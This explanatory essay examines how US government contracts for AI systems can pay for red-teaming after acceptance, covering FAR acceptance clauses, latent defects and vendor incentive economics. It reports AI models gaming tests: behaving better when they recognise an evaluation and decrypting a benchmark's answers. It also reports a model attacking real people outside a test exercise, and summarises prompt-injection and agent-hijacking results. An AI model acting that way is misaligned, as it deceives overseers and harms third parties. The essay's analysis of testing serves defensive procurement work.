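# How government AI contracts can pay for adversarial testing after delivery

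## What does a government buy when it buys an AI system, and when does it accept it?

Private companies sell governments artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots that answer questions about benefits, programs that sort applications, and software that identifies vehicles in drone footage. Usually, an agency publishes what it needs, companies bid, and the winner delivers the system under a procurement contract. The agency then checks the system, accepts it and pays. *Acceptance* is the government's formal acknowledgment that a product or service meets the contract. After acceptance, the government owes the price and has fewer remedies if it later finds a problem.

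That order of events suits a lorry, because a single inspection can show whether its brakes work. An AI system is harder to inspect once and for all, because people keep inventing new ways to attack it and vendors keep changing it. Red-teaming, or adversarial evaluation, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Whether anyone pays for this testing to continue after acceptance, and for the vendor to fix the weaknesses it finds, depends on contract terms that both sides settle before the testing starts. In the United States, most of those terms come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

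### Red-teaming and the tests it resembles

In an adversarial evaluation, often called red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, leak information or misbehave. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, define it for AI as structured testing for flaws, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's help. They think the practice has become too narrow and that red teams, including lawyers and managers, should question a project from its conception. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, define red teaming by its imitation of a realistic adversary, and want it to cover the whole system, including ordinary software. Their definition is more useful for a contract because a buyer can count attack attempts and successes, while open-ended questioning of a project is hard to price.

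A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks that testers score the same way for every system, so a buyer can use it to compare vendors. However, testers don't change the tasks in response to a system's answers. A red-teamer who gets a refusal rephrases the request and tries again, so the result depends on who attacked the system and for how long.

Security penetration testing is closer to adversarial testing of AI because penetration testers also attack the system. But their usual targets are networks, access controls and code, and a small code change often fixes the flaws they find. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported a team exploiting an AI component. An agency that orders a conventional penetration test of its chatbot may therefore learn very little about the model, even if the test reveals a good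 deal about the login page.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a written standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality management. It does not itself involve attacking the system. An authorization to operate is the official decision that a system's security risk is acceptable on government networks, and it is also a judgement about evidence that other people gathered. A chatbot can have good benchmark scores, a clean penetration test and an authorization even if no one has ever tried to use prompts to make it misbehave.

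### One purchase from start to finish

A hypothetical benefits agency wants a chatbot on its public website. The vendor will host it, so the model will run on the vendor's computers and the agency will buy access. The agency's contracting officer, who has legal authority to sign, change and end the contract, issues a solicitation. This document asks companies for offers.

The vendor already sells its chatbot to businesses, so the purchase counts as commercial. Part 12 of the FAR requires agencies to buy commercial products and services when these meet their needs (*Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services*, 2025, which shows the 2025 rewrite alongside the old text). The contract terms resemble those of private sales and are less demanding than those for a custom-built product.

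The solicitation contains a schedule of line items, each with its own description and price, such as setup, a year of access and perhaps a round of attack testing. Further years are options, which let the agency extend the contract at a price fixed now. Agencies favour options partly because Congress provides much of their money a year at a time. The agency normally adds up the option prices when it compares offers, but this doesn't commit it to using the options. Testing can also be an option, in which case it happens only if the contracting officer sends written notice within the agreed period.

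Suppose the agency signs a one-year contract on 1 October. The vendor connects the chatbot to the website and formally offers it for acceptance ("tenders" it) on 1 December. The agency tests it for two weeks, accepts it on 15 December and pays. If the agency wants a second year, it must give preliminary notice under the standard option clause, by default at least 60 days before the contract expires, which here means by 1 August. This notice doesn't commit the agency to renewing, and the contract ends on 30 September unless the agency also gives final notice. The agency can also end the contract early, either for its own convenience, in which case it pays for the share of the work done plus reasonable charges, or for cause if the vendor defaults.

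Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor receives the agreed sum whatever its costs. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the vendor's allowable costs, usually with a fee and sometimes with an award fee that depends on how officials rate the work. Part 12 favours fixed prices for commercial purchases as far as practicable. But every hour a fixed-price vendor spends looking for unreported flaws reduces its profit. Cost reimbursement removes that problem but gives the vendor little reason to limit the hours it spends.

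Time-and-materials contracts, which pay hourly rates up to a ceiling, seem to suit red-teaming because nobody knows beforehand how long it will take to find a flaw. Part 12 allows them for commercial services bought competitively, if sellers commonly offer the service that way and the contracting officer records why a fixed price would not suit. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* is stricter. Defence buyers may use these contracts only for services that support a commercial product and for emergency repairs, unless the head of the agency approves another use.

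Some agencies, especially in defence, can instead use an other transaction agreement, which is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and is often used for prototypes. The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch and often tie payment to milestones, which can include continued red-teaming. If they forget to include it, no standard inspection clause applies by default.

### What the acceptance clause gives the government

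FAR clause 52.212-4 governs acceptance in commercial purchases. Two versions of it are in use because the government is rewriting the whole FAR and letting agencies use the new text before it becomes formal regulation. The Department of Commerce (2025) gave its contracting officers revised language for Parts 1 through 53, and the Pentagon has required the new Part 12 since 1 February 2026. Virtually all agencies have switched, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The government formally proposed Part 12 and its clauses on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October and no date for final rules. The rewrite changes little about acceptance. The inspection paragraph moves from (a) in the codified *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026) to (b) in the rewritten *Part 52* (2025), with almost the same wording.

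The vendor may tender only what conforms to the contract. Under Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers quality assurance, the government must rely on the vendor to do all the testing that a commercial service needs before tender. After tender, the government may run its own inspections or tests. The clause prescribes no method, so a red-team exercise would qualify. But the agency can reject the chatbot only for failing to meet the contract, and if the contract doesn't require it to resist attacks, a successful attack gives the agency no clear ground for rejection.

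If the chatbot fails, the contracting officer should reject it promptly and give reasons, because the law may treat silence as acceptance. The officer can instead accept it conditionally for reasons such as urgency. The vendor then has to correct the fault by a set date, and the agency generally withholds at least the estimated cost of the correction. This is the closest the ordinary rules come to a holdback for safety repairs, but it covers only faults already found.

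After acceptance, the agency can still require the vendor to repair or replace a defective product, or redo defective work, at no extra charge. If that would not fix the defect, the agency can seek a price reduction. It has to act within a reasonable time after it discovered, or should have discovered, the defect, and before the item changes substantially. The vendor also warrants that the product is merchantable and fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. The vendor is not liable for consequential damages, which are further losses caused by a defect, unless an express warranty provides for them.

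Outside commercial buying, the standard clause for fixed-price supplies makes acceptance final except for latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud. A latent defect is a flaw that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have found. Any other flaw present at acceptance is a patent defect, and the government generally can't seek a remedy for it after acceptance. A vendor that forged its test results would fall under the fraud exception. Under time-and-materials contracts for commercial services, the agency has six months after acceptance to demand corrections, and it pays for the labour at rates that exclude profit. If a failure stems from fraud or wilful misconduct by the vendor's managers, the agency can require the vendor to correct it free of charge at any time.

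It is doubtful that the commercial clause suits a chatbot. According to the codified guidance in *12.402 Acceptance* (2026), the acceptance paragraph assumes that the government will rely on the vendor's assurances, and it generally fits noncomplex products. For complex products or critical uses, the contracting officer must add other inspection procedures in an addendum. In the rewritten Part 12, section 12.402 contains guidelines for very small purchases, so an officer using the new text will not find this instruction there.

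Under 52.212-4, the parties can change the terms only by written agreement, so an agency that thinks of a new test in month four needs the vendor's consent and will probably have to pay for it. The clause also ranks the contract documents in case they conflict, with the schedule first, addenda fourth, the inspection paragraph sixth and the specification last. A right to keep testing is therefore strongest as a line item in the schedule and weakest as a sentence in the technical specification. The codified version ranks software licences with the addenda, above the inspection paragraph. A vendor's standard licence that forbids adversarial testing could therefore prevail over the government's right to test, even though, under Part 46, agencies may not let a contract preclude inspection. The rewrite drops the mention of licences. The General Services Administration, the government's central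 buying agency, has drafted a separate clause for AI.

### An attack invented six months later

Suppose a researcher publishes a new trick on 15 June. A user pastes in a long fictional letter with instructions buried in it, and the chatbot prints another claimant's address. Nobody had tried this in December. Has the vendor broken the contract?

Whether the June attack reveals a breach depends on what the vendor promised. If the vendor promised that the chatbot would pass a named test in December, there is no breach, because it passed. There is also no breach if the vendor promised to block attacks known at delivery, because this one was not yet known. But if the contract required that the chatbot never disclose one claimant's records to another, the chatbot fell short from its first day, because the same letter would have worked in December if anyone had sent it. No reasonable inspection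 would have found that weakness, so "latent defect" seems the right name for it.

Vendors can reasonably object that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Researchers have worked for over a decade on doctored images that fool image classifiers, with little progress. If every chatbot on the market yields to some hidden instruction, one that does so is arguably merchantable, and the agency should have known what it was buying. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unfixable weakness as a class, and each specific form of the attack as a separate vulnerability. The vendor would argue that the defect is the class, which specialists knew about in December, while the agency would argue that it is the particular attack, which nobody yet knew about. The choice matters a great deal under 52.212-4 because the time for complaint runs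 from when the agency should have discovered the defect. The parties could settle the point in advance by agreeing that a new attack within a known class counts as a newly discovered defect.

An agency can get a remedy more easily if it accepts and pays for access month by month. Part 46 defines acceptance to include the approval of specific services rendered, so June's service is arguably a separate delivery. The agency can refuse that month's service or demand reperformance without proving anything about the system's condition in December. If it accepted the whole year at once, it has probably given up that option.

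Even an agency that clearly wins a dispute may recover little. If the problem can't be fixed, the agency can only get a price reduction, and the cost of helping people whose addresses leaked may well count as consequential damage. The unexercised option could give the agency more leverage, since the vendor knows that the agency has to indicate by 1 August whether it intends to exercise it.

Now suppose that the vendor replaced the underlying model in March. The government must use its rights before "any substantial change occurs in the condition of the item", unless the defect itself caused the change. A new model is about as substantial a change as a chatbot can undergo. The wording closely follows the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law for sales of goods in American states. In those sales the buyer usually has the goods, so any change is likely to be the buyer's doing. But a hosted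 chatbot stays with the seller, and the wording doesn't distinguish between changes made by the buyer and changes made by the seller. Read literally, it could let a vendor extinguish a complaint by shipping an update. An agency would have a fair argument against that reading, but it would be better off with a contract that rules it out.

| What happened before the June attack | How the fault looks | What the agency can argue |
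|---|---|---|
| The vendor changed nothing | An old flaw, found late | The vendor owes a free repair or a price reduction |
| The vendor replaced the model and the agency accepted the new one | A flaw in the March model | The same remedies, with March as the acceptance date |
| The vendor replaced the model without tendering the new one | Disputed: the vendor will treat months of use and payment as acceptance | The agency never accepted the new model and can still reject it |
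| The vendor replaced the model to cure this same weakness, and failed | An old flaw that survived its repair | The defect caused the change, so the agency's rights survive |
| The agency connected a new database, and the attack works only through it | A new fault on the buyer's side | Very little; the repair is probably extra work at extra cost |

To know which row applies, someone has to run the June attack against the December model. If the attack works, the December model already had the flaw, and if it works only on the replacement, the vendor introduced the flaw in March. The vendor holds the only copy of the December model, so unless the contract required the vendor to keep that copy and let the agency test it, neither side may be able to find out.

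## Why does a test passed at delivery stop being good evidence?

The benefits chatbot passed its test in December and leaked an address in June. This can happen in four ways. Attackers can develop new attacks, the vendor can change the model, or the agency can connect the chatbot to tools and data it did not have at delivery. The model may also have behaved unusually well in December because it detected that it was being tested. Each cause calls for a different retest, so a contract that simply orders "annual testing" will probably buy too much of one kind and too little of another.

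### New attacks on an unchanged system

The clearest measurement comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2025, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tested an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent later reads.

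CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces from the university ETH Zurich. In each trial, the agent gets a legitimate task and, while doing it, comes across planted instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent follows them. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 and then one of the best models at resisting such attacks.

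The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random selection of office tasks and measuring them on tasks they had set aside. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and workplace-chat settings, although they were written for office tasks.

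The model did not change between the 11% and 81% results. An agency that accepted it based on the first figure would have had an accurate measurement, but only of how it handled old attacks. The team used set-aside tasks, so practice on the same questions can't explain the jump. The result still covers only one model, and professional red-teamers are more skilled than most people who might attack a benefits office's system. But attackers can sometimes succeed by repeating an attack they already have, because a model's output varies between attempts. When CAISI tried each of five harmful tasks 25 times instead of once, average success rose from 57% to 80%.

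In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 12 published defences, some against hijacking and others against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, trained attack models and a competition with more than 500 people. Their success rate was above 90% against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist planted instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of attacks.

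These attackers had plenty of computing power, and against the filters their search could use the filter's confidence in each verdict, which an ordinary attacker might not be able to see. Some also knew the design they were attacking. One defence failed 76% of the time against attackers who didn't know how it worked and 95% against attackers who did. Even allowing for these advantages, the main problem is that the inventors had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. On a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, broke every one. So an agency that buys only automated retesting will miss some successful attacks, or at least would have in 2025.

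The largest experiment of that year was a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated deployments. Over 62,000 succeeded, including at least one against every model. When the organisers replayed a selection of the successful attacks, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

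Those models are now old, and later ones have done better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second Gray Swan competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have also since been superseded. UK AISI testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. With a later generation of models they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still bypass every system they tested, though, and several hours of a specialist's time costs very little next to a government contract.

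In the second competition, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. This was partly because people reused working attacks with small changes, which still counted because the organisers removed only exact duplicates.

If the system hasn't changed, the agency needs to retest it only with new attacks, because replaying December's attacks will mostly reproduce December's result. The new attacks can include ones found on other models, since many transfer. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. When someone publishes an attack that broke a well-defended competitor, the agency therefore has good reason to test its own chatbot that week, even if the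 annual test isn't due.

### A different model behind the same web page

Vendors replace models because the new ones are usually better, and sometimes they also resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. Of these, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, so an agency whose vendor made that switch would have benefited.

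But the 16% probably understates the newer model's vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so none of those attacks were written for it, while many people had spent weeks attacking Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's study suggests that attacks written for Gemini 3 Pro may succeed more often. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but the attack success rate reached 81% once red-teamers targeted it specifically.

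A buyer also can't infer that a new model is safer because the vendor says it is more capable. Across the 13 competition models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between scores on a hard science test and resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Smaller changes can matter too. In the replay, 30% of attacks succeeded against the version of Kimi K2 that reasons step by step before answering, compared with 35% against the version that doesn't. A vendor might switch to the second version to save computing costs without considering it a new model.

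After a change of model, very little of the old evidence carries over. The agency should first replay its saved attacks, which is cheap and shows whether earlier fixes still hold, and then run a new round of red-teaming designed for the new version. After a change of settings, the saved attacks and a short new round may be enough. The agency can do this only if the vendor has to tell it about changes.

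### New tools and new data

The agency can also make the December result obsolete by giving the chatbot more access. A chatbot that only explains published rules has little worth stealing. If the agency then lets it read claimants' letters and look up their records, an attacker can hide instructions in a letter to try to get those records, even though the model is the same one that passed.

In the 2025 competition, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, while attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1%. For leaks of confidential information the rates were 7.8% and 29.8%, and for forbidden actions 4.2% and 36.8%. The two routes did not involve identical scenarios, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of an agency adding a data source. But the gap is large and appears in every category where the organisers tried both routes.

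The kind of tool also affects the result. In the 2026 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and 8.9% of the time when it called tools directly. Most of the other models that could work both ways did worse with direct tools, so an agency can't use a fixed conversion to adjust a result from one setup for another.

CAISI ran into the same problem when testing an agent with AgentDojo. The original list of harmful tasks did not include running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or writing a personalised scam email to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI added all three, and the agent frequently complied. A pass on the original list would not have shown whether the agent would do any of them.

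After a new connection is added, the retest can be narrower than after a change of model. Testers should attack through the new connection and check what the existing tools can now do with the data it provides. For example, an email tool that was harmless when the chatbot had access only to published rules can become a way to send records outside the agency. Testers should also repeat old attacks through the chat where the new connection changes what an attacker would get.

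### A model that recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, in which case a pass was weak evidence from the start. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in pre-release testing by the UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

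A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

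Two experiments measured the effect on behaviour, with conflicting results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt to tell the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, it is a problem for buyers, because a single version update turned a fairly informative test into a misleading one.

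*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Success rates moved in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the other when it was wrong. This may partly reconcile the two experiments, since peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

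Neither experiment measured resistance to hijacking, so applying their results to red-teaming is an extrapolation, though it seems a reasonable one. A model might reject a planted instruction in an obviously fake inbox and follow the same instruction in a real one, or it might do the reverse because it misinterprets the exercise. So the agency doesn't know how far off the December figure is, or in which direction.

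A model may also recognise a fixed, public test and find its answers. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, in some cases the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers (*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, 2026). An agency that prints its acceptance test in the solicitation runs a similar risk.

To deal with all this, the agency would have to repeat the test under conditions that resemble ordinary work, using the real interface, realistic records and unpublished attacks mixed into normal traffic. It should also compare the model's choices in tests with its choices in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Much of this has to wait until after delivery, because the agency has no real use of its own to compare with until then.

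### What a pass is still worth

An acceptance test remains useful, but a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Nasr and colleagues point out that testing can never prove a defence robust, because testers can only try hard to break it and fail. A successful attack proves that the tested version is not robust, even if the vendor objects that the model knew the situation was artificial. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows it believed it was in a simulation.

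A failed test is still a sound reason to reject a system, provided the contract requires what the test measured. A pass is mainly useful for choosing between vendors. The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is large enough to matter, and CAISI recommends such comparisons for that purpose in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, its summary of the 2026 results. A pass also gives later testers a baseline, if someone records the model version, settings, connections and attacks. But it is a poor basis for a final payment that assumes two years of safe operation.

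### When is one good test plus monitoring enough?

A budget officer could accept all of this and still refuse to pay for more red-teaming. The agency could test hard at delivery, choose a model that resists attacks well, keep logs, and deal with problems as they appear. There are good arguments for this. Models have become harder to break. Contestants in the 2026 competition could read the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks of that kind. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters stop some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks, which are probably most of what a small agency faces. According to 凤凰网, the UK AISI also still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

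An agency can't assume it will notice a successful attack. In most of the 2026 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it, so users would have had no reason to complain. The agent's activity logs would have recorded the harmful action, but they are so long and complicated that Dziemian and colleagues doubt people can inspect them effectively. Monitoring might detect hundreds of failed attempts, but an attacker can practise on another company's model, or on a private account with the same vendor, and send the agency only the attack that works.

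Automated monitors can read more than people can, but their job is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the UK AISI had expected. Even when a monitor detects that a claimant's address has leaked, it can't undo the leak.

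The budget officer is right about some uses. One good test and ordinary monitoring should be enough when the system reads only material that the agency wrote or has already published, holds nothing private, can't send or change anything, and gives its output to a person who will check it. Tools that suggest plainer wording for leaflets or draft summaries of published guidance for staff to correct meet these conditions. An attacker would gain almost nothing from either, and staff can delete a bad sentence. The agency should still rerun its delivery test when the vendor changes the model, which costs little if it kept the test. The benefits chatbot might also have qualified if it had only explained the published rules, but it stopped qualifying when it could look up a claimant's address.

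## What do vendors do when their pay depends on passing a test?

In December the benefits agency can see whether the chatbot passes, but not how many hours the vendor's engineers then spend looking for new attacks or what they do with the flaws they find. Economists call such work hidden effort. A buyer can't enforce a promise to try hard because it can't check whether the vendor kept it, so it can instead pay for results that become more likely when the vendor tries.

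### What a pass has to earn

Suppose a new red team will attack the chatbot six months after acceptance. The vendor chooses a level of effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of passing. The effort costs ½*ke*², where *k* measures how expensive it is to make the system robust. The cost rises with the square of effort because engineers make the cheap repairs first. If a pass earns the vendor *w*, its expected profit from the test is

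*we* − ½*ke*²

A little more effort earns the vendor *w* per unit and costs *ke* per unit, so the vendor increases effort until the two are equal, at *e* = *w*/*k*.

Suppose *k* is $2 million (all figures in this example are illustrative). If the agency pays the whole price in December, *w* and the vendor's effort are both zero. If $1 million depends on the test, the vendor chooses an effort of 0.5. It spends $250,000 and expects to receive $500,000, for an average gain of $250,000.

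The December payment doesn't appear in the formula because the vendor keeps it whether or not the chatbot passes the test. An agency that pays $5 million for the chatbot instead of $3 million therefore gets no extra work in June. A $1 million bonus and a $1 million holdback from the price produce the same effort, although a vendor that expects to lose the holdback half the time will raise its bid to compensate.

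To raise the vendor's chance of passing from 0.5 to 1, the agency must double the reward to $2 million, and the vendor's costs rise from $250,000 to $1 million. The vendor also bears a risk that the formula leaves out. A small company may not be able to risk $1 million on a roughly even chance of passing, so it will ask for a higher price or decline to bid.

In practice, effort rarely falls to zero, because vendors also care about their reputation and the next contract. If a pass raises the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points and renewal is worth $2 million in profit, a pass is worth $400,000 even without a bonus, and the vendor chooses an effort of 0.2. That incentive weakens if the agency has built its website around the chatbot and the vendor knows the agency will renew anyway.

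### Work that the test doesn't measure

The formula assumes that passing the test is the vendor's whole job. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher's time and attention are limited, so a stronger reward for scores can draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. They concluded that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it, and that a flat salary is sometimes best.

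The same thing can happen to the chatbot. Suppose the vendor values protecting claimants' records against every kind of attack at $300,000, because it cares about its reputation. With *k* still at $2 million, the vendor puts in an effort of 0.15 without any bonus. The agency then offers $1 million for resisting a fixed list of old attacks. If the same engineers do both jobs and can switch freely between them, they'll spend all their time on the list and none on general protection. This is an extreme case, since some repairs help against both old and new attacks. But the agency could pay $1 million and get a chatbot that is easier to break with an unlisted attack than it would have been without the bonus.

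Holmström and Milgrom's result means that a large reward needs a test that covers most of what the agency cares about, which fixed lists don't. The agency can still pay for passing a narrow test, but a smaller reward is safer.

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, looked at the vendor's other temptation, which is to save money in ways the contract doesn't rule out. They asked when a government should hire a private company to run a prison. The company can cut costs in ways that lower quality, such as hiring less qualified guards, and no contract can list every such cut. The company keeps all the savings, while the prisoners and the government bear the damage. If it thinks of an improvement the contract doesn't require, it has to negotiate for extra money and will probably get only part of the benefit.

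In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, a private company also has more reason to innovate than a civil servant, who gets even less of the benefit, so they didn't conclude that governments should run everything themselves. The case for contracting out weakens when cost-cutting does serious harm that the contract can't prevent. The vendor of a hosted chatbot has many ways to cut costs like this. It can switch off step-by-step reasoning to reduce computing costs, or give its best security engineers to another customer. Neither change would break the contract unless the agency had included a term covering it.

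### When the vendor finds the flaw first

The vendor usually knows its product best, so it may find a flaw before anyone else does, although the example so far has assumed that everyone learns of flaws at the same time. Suppose its engineers discover the buried-letter attack in March, three months before the researcher publishes it. Repairing the flaw costs $50,000, while hiding it, perhaps with a filter that stops the most obvious version of the attack, costs $10,000. If someone else later finds the hidden flaw, the vendor loses $400,000 in emergency work, price reductions and lost business.

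Let *p* be the chance that someone else finds it. Repair is cheaper if

$50,000 < $10,000 + $400,000 × *p*

so the vendor repairs only if *p* is above 10%. If nobody tests the chatbot after acceptance, *p* may well be lower than that. Continued red-teaming therefore has a value beyond the flaws it finds, because it raises the chance that a hidden flaw will come out.

An agency might also want to charge the vendor for every flaw, including those the vendor reports itself. This would give the vendor less financial reason to report flaws, though it seems fair because a flaw is the same whoever reports it.

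| What happens when the vendor reports a flaw and repairs it | Cost to the vendor | The vendor repairs if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
| The agency charges nothing | $50,000 | 10% |
| The agency charges $100,000 | $150,000 | 35% |
| The agency charges $400,000 | $450,000 | Never (it would need 110%) |
| The agency pays $40,000 towards the repair | $10,000 | 0% |

The table assumes that the vendor can't repair the flaw without reporting it, but a vendor that hosts its own model often can. If such a vendor is charged for reported flaws, it may still be willing to repair them secretly. The chatbot then gets safer, but the agency never learns that the flaw existed, so it can't check whether anyone used it between December and March.

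The bonus from the first model can also discourage the vendor from reporting flaws. If reporting the March flaw counts as failing the June test, the vendor loses $1 million by reporting. Even if discovery by someone else would also cost it the $1 million, it will report only when the chance of discovery is above 74%. A contract that pays for passes therefore needs a rule that a flaw the vendor reports and repairs before the test doesn't count against it. If the payment in the table's last row were above $50,000, the vendor would profit from every flaw, including any it created, so the agency should pay no more than the repair costs.

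The vendor may also choose not to look for flaws. Suppose the $400,000 applies only to flaws the vendor knew about, while any other flaw costs it the ordinary $50,000 repair. A vendor that searches pays for the search and the repair, while one that doesn't search pays only for the repair, and only if somebody else finds the flaw. The agency can remove this advantage by charging the same amount for any serious flaw that outsiders find, whether or not the vendor knew about it. The agency also wouldn't have to prove what the vendor's engineers knew.

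### Ninety per cent of the fee

When tests are incomplete, officials can judge the vendor's performance as a whole. The US Defense Department has long done this with award fees. A board usually meets every six months, compares the vendor's work with a written plan, and recommends how much of the available fee to pay. A senior official then decides. In principle, the board can reward care that no test would have measured. Incentive fees depend less on judgement because they follow a formula, such as paying the vendor a share of every dollar saved below a target cost.

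The best evidence on both comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) examined a random sample of 93 contracts from 597 that used these fees and were active between fiscal years 1999 and 2003. Each had at least one transaction of $10 million or more. The auditors read the contract files and questioned the officials in charge.

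They estimated that the department had paid about $8 billion in award fees on these contracts, and that the vendor on the median contract had received 90% of the fee available so far. Vendors received 70% or less in only 9% of the evaluation periods, and nothing in 1%. The fees had little connection with the programmes' performance. Four of the largest programmes were late and well over budget, yet their main contractors received most of the available fees.

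| Programme | Rise in development cost | Delay | Share of available award fee paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 41% | 33 months | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | 47% | 27 months | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter (F-35) | 30% | 11 months | 100% |
| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | 99.5% | More than 12 months | 74% |

The Joint Strike Fighter reached 100% through rollover, in which officials move a fee the vendor failed to earn into a later period. Officials did this in about half of the award-fee contracts, giving vendors at least a second chance at an estimated $669 million. In the first model, a vendor that has just failed can expect a profit of $250,000 from a second chance at the full $1 million. Passing the first time is then worth only $750,000 more than failing, so the vendor's effort falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

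When a chatbot fails a security test, the agency wants the vendor to repair it and try again, so it makes sense to offer some reward for the second attempt, but less than for the first. The Energy Department later adopted a similar rule, under which a contractor could recover only part of a missed fee, depending on how close it had come to earning it.

Most boards met as planned and most of their members had training, so poor administration doesn't seem to explain the generous payments. GAO cited earlier research that found many officials assumed the vendor should get the full fee and then looked for reasons to deduct. The criteria were also often soft. On one Navy ship contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on things like responsive managers and on-time paperwork. A chatbot vendor could score very well on such criteria by answering emails quickly and filing reports on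 time.

Officials thought the fees had improved performance on 77% of the contracts, and often cited more attention from the vendor's management. They may be right about the attention, but the department had no data on whether the fees improved results and didn't track how much it paid in fees.

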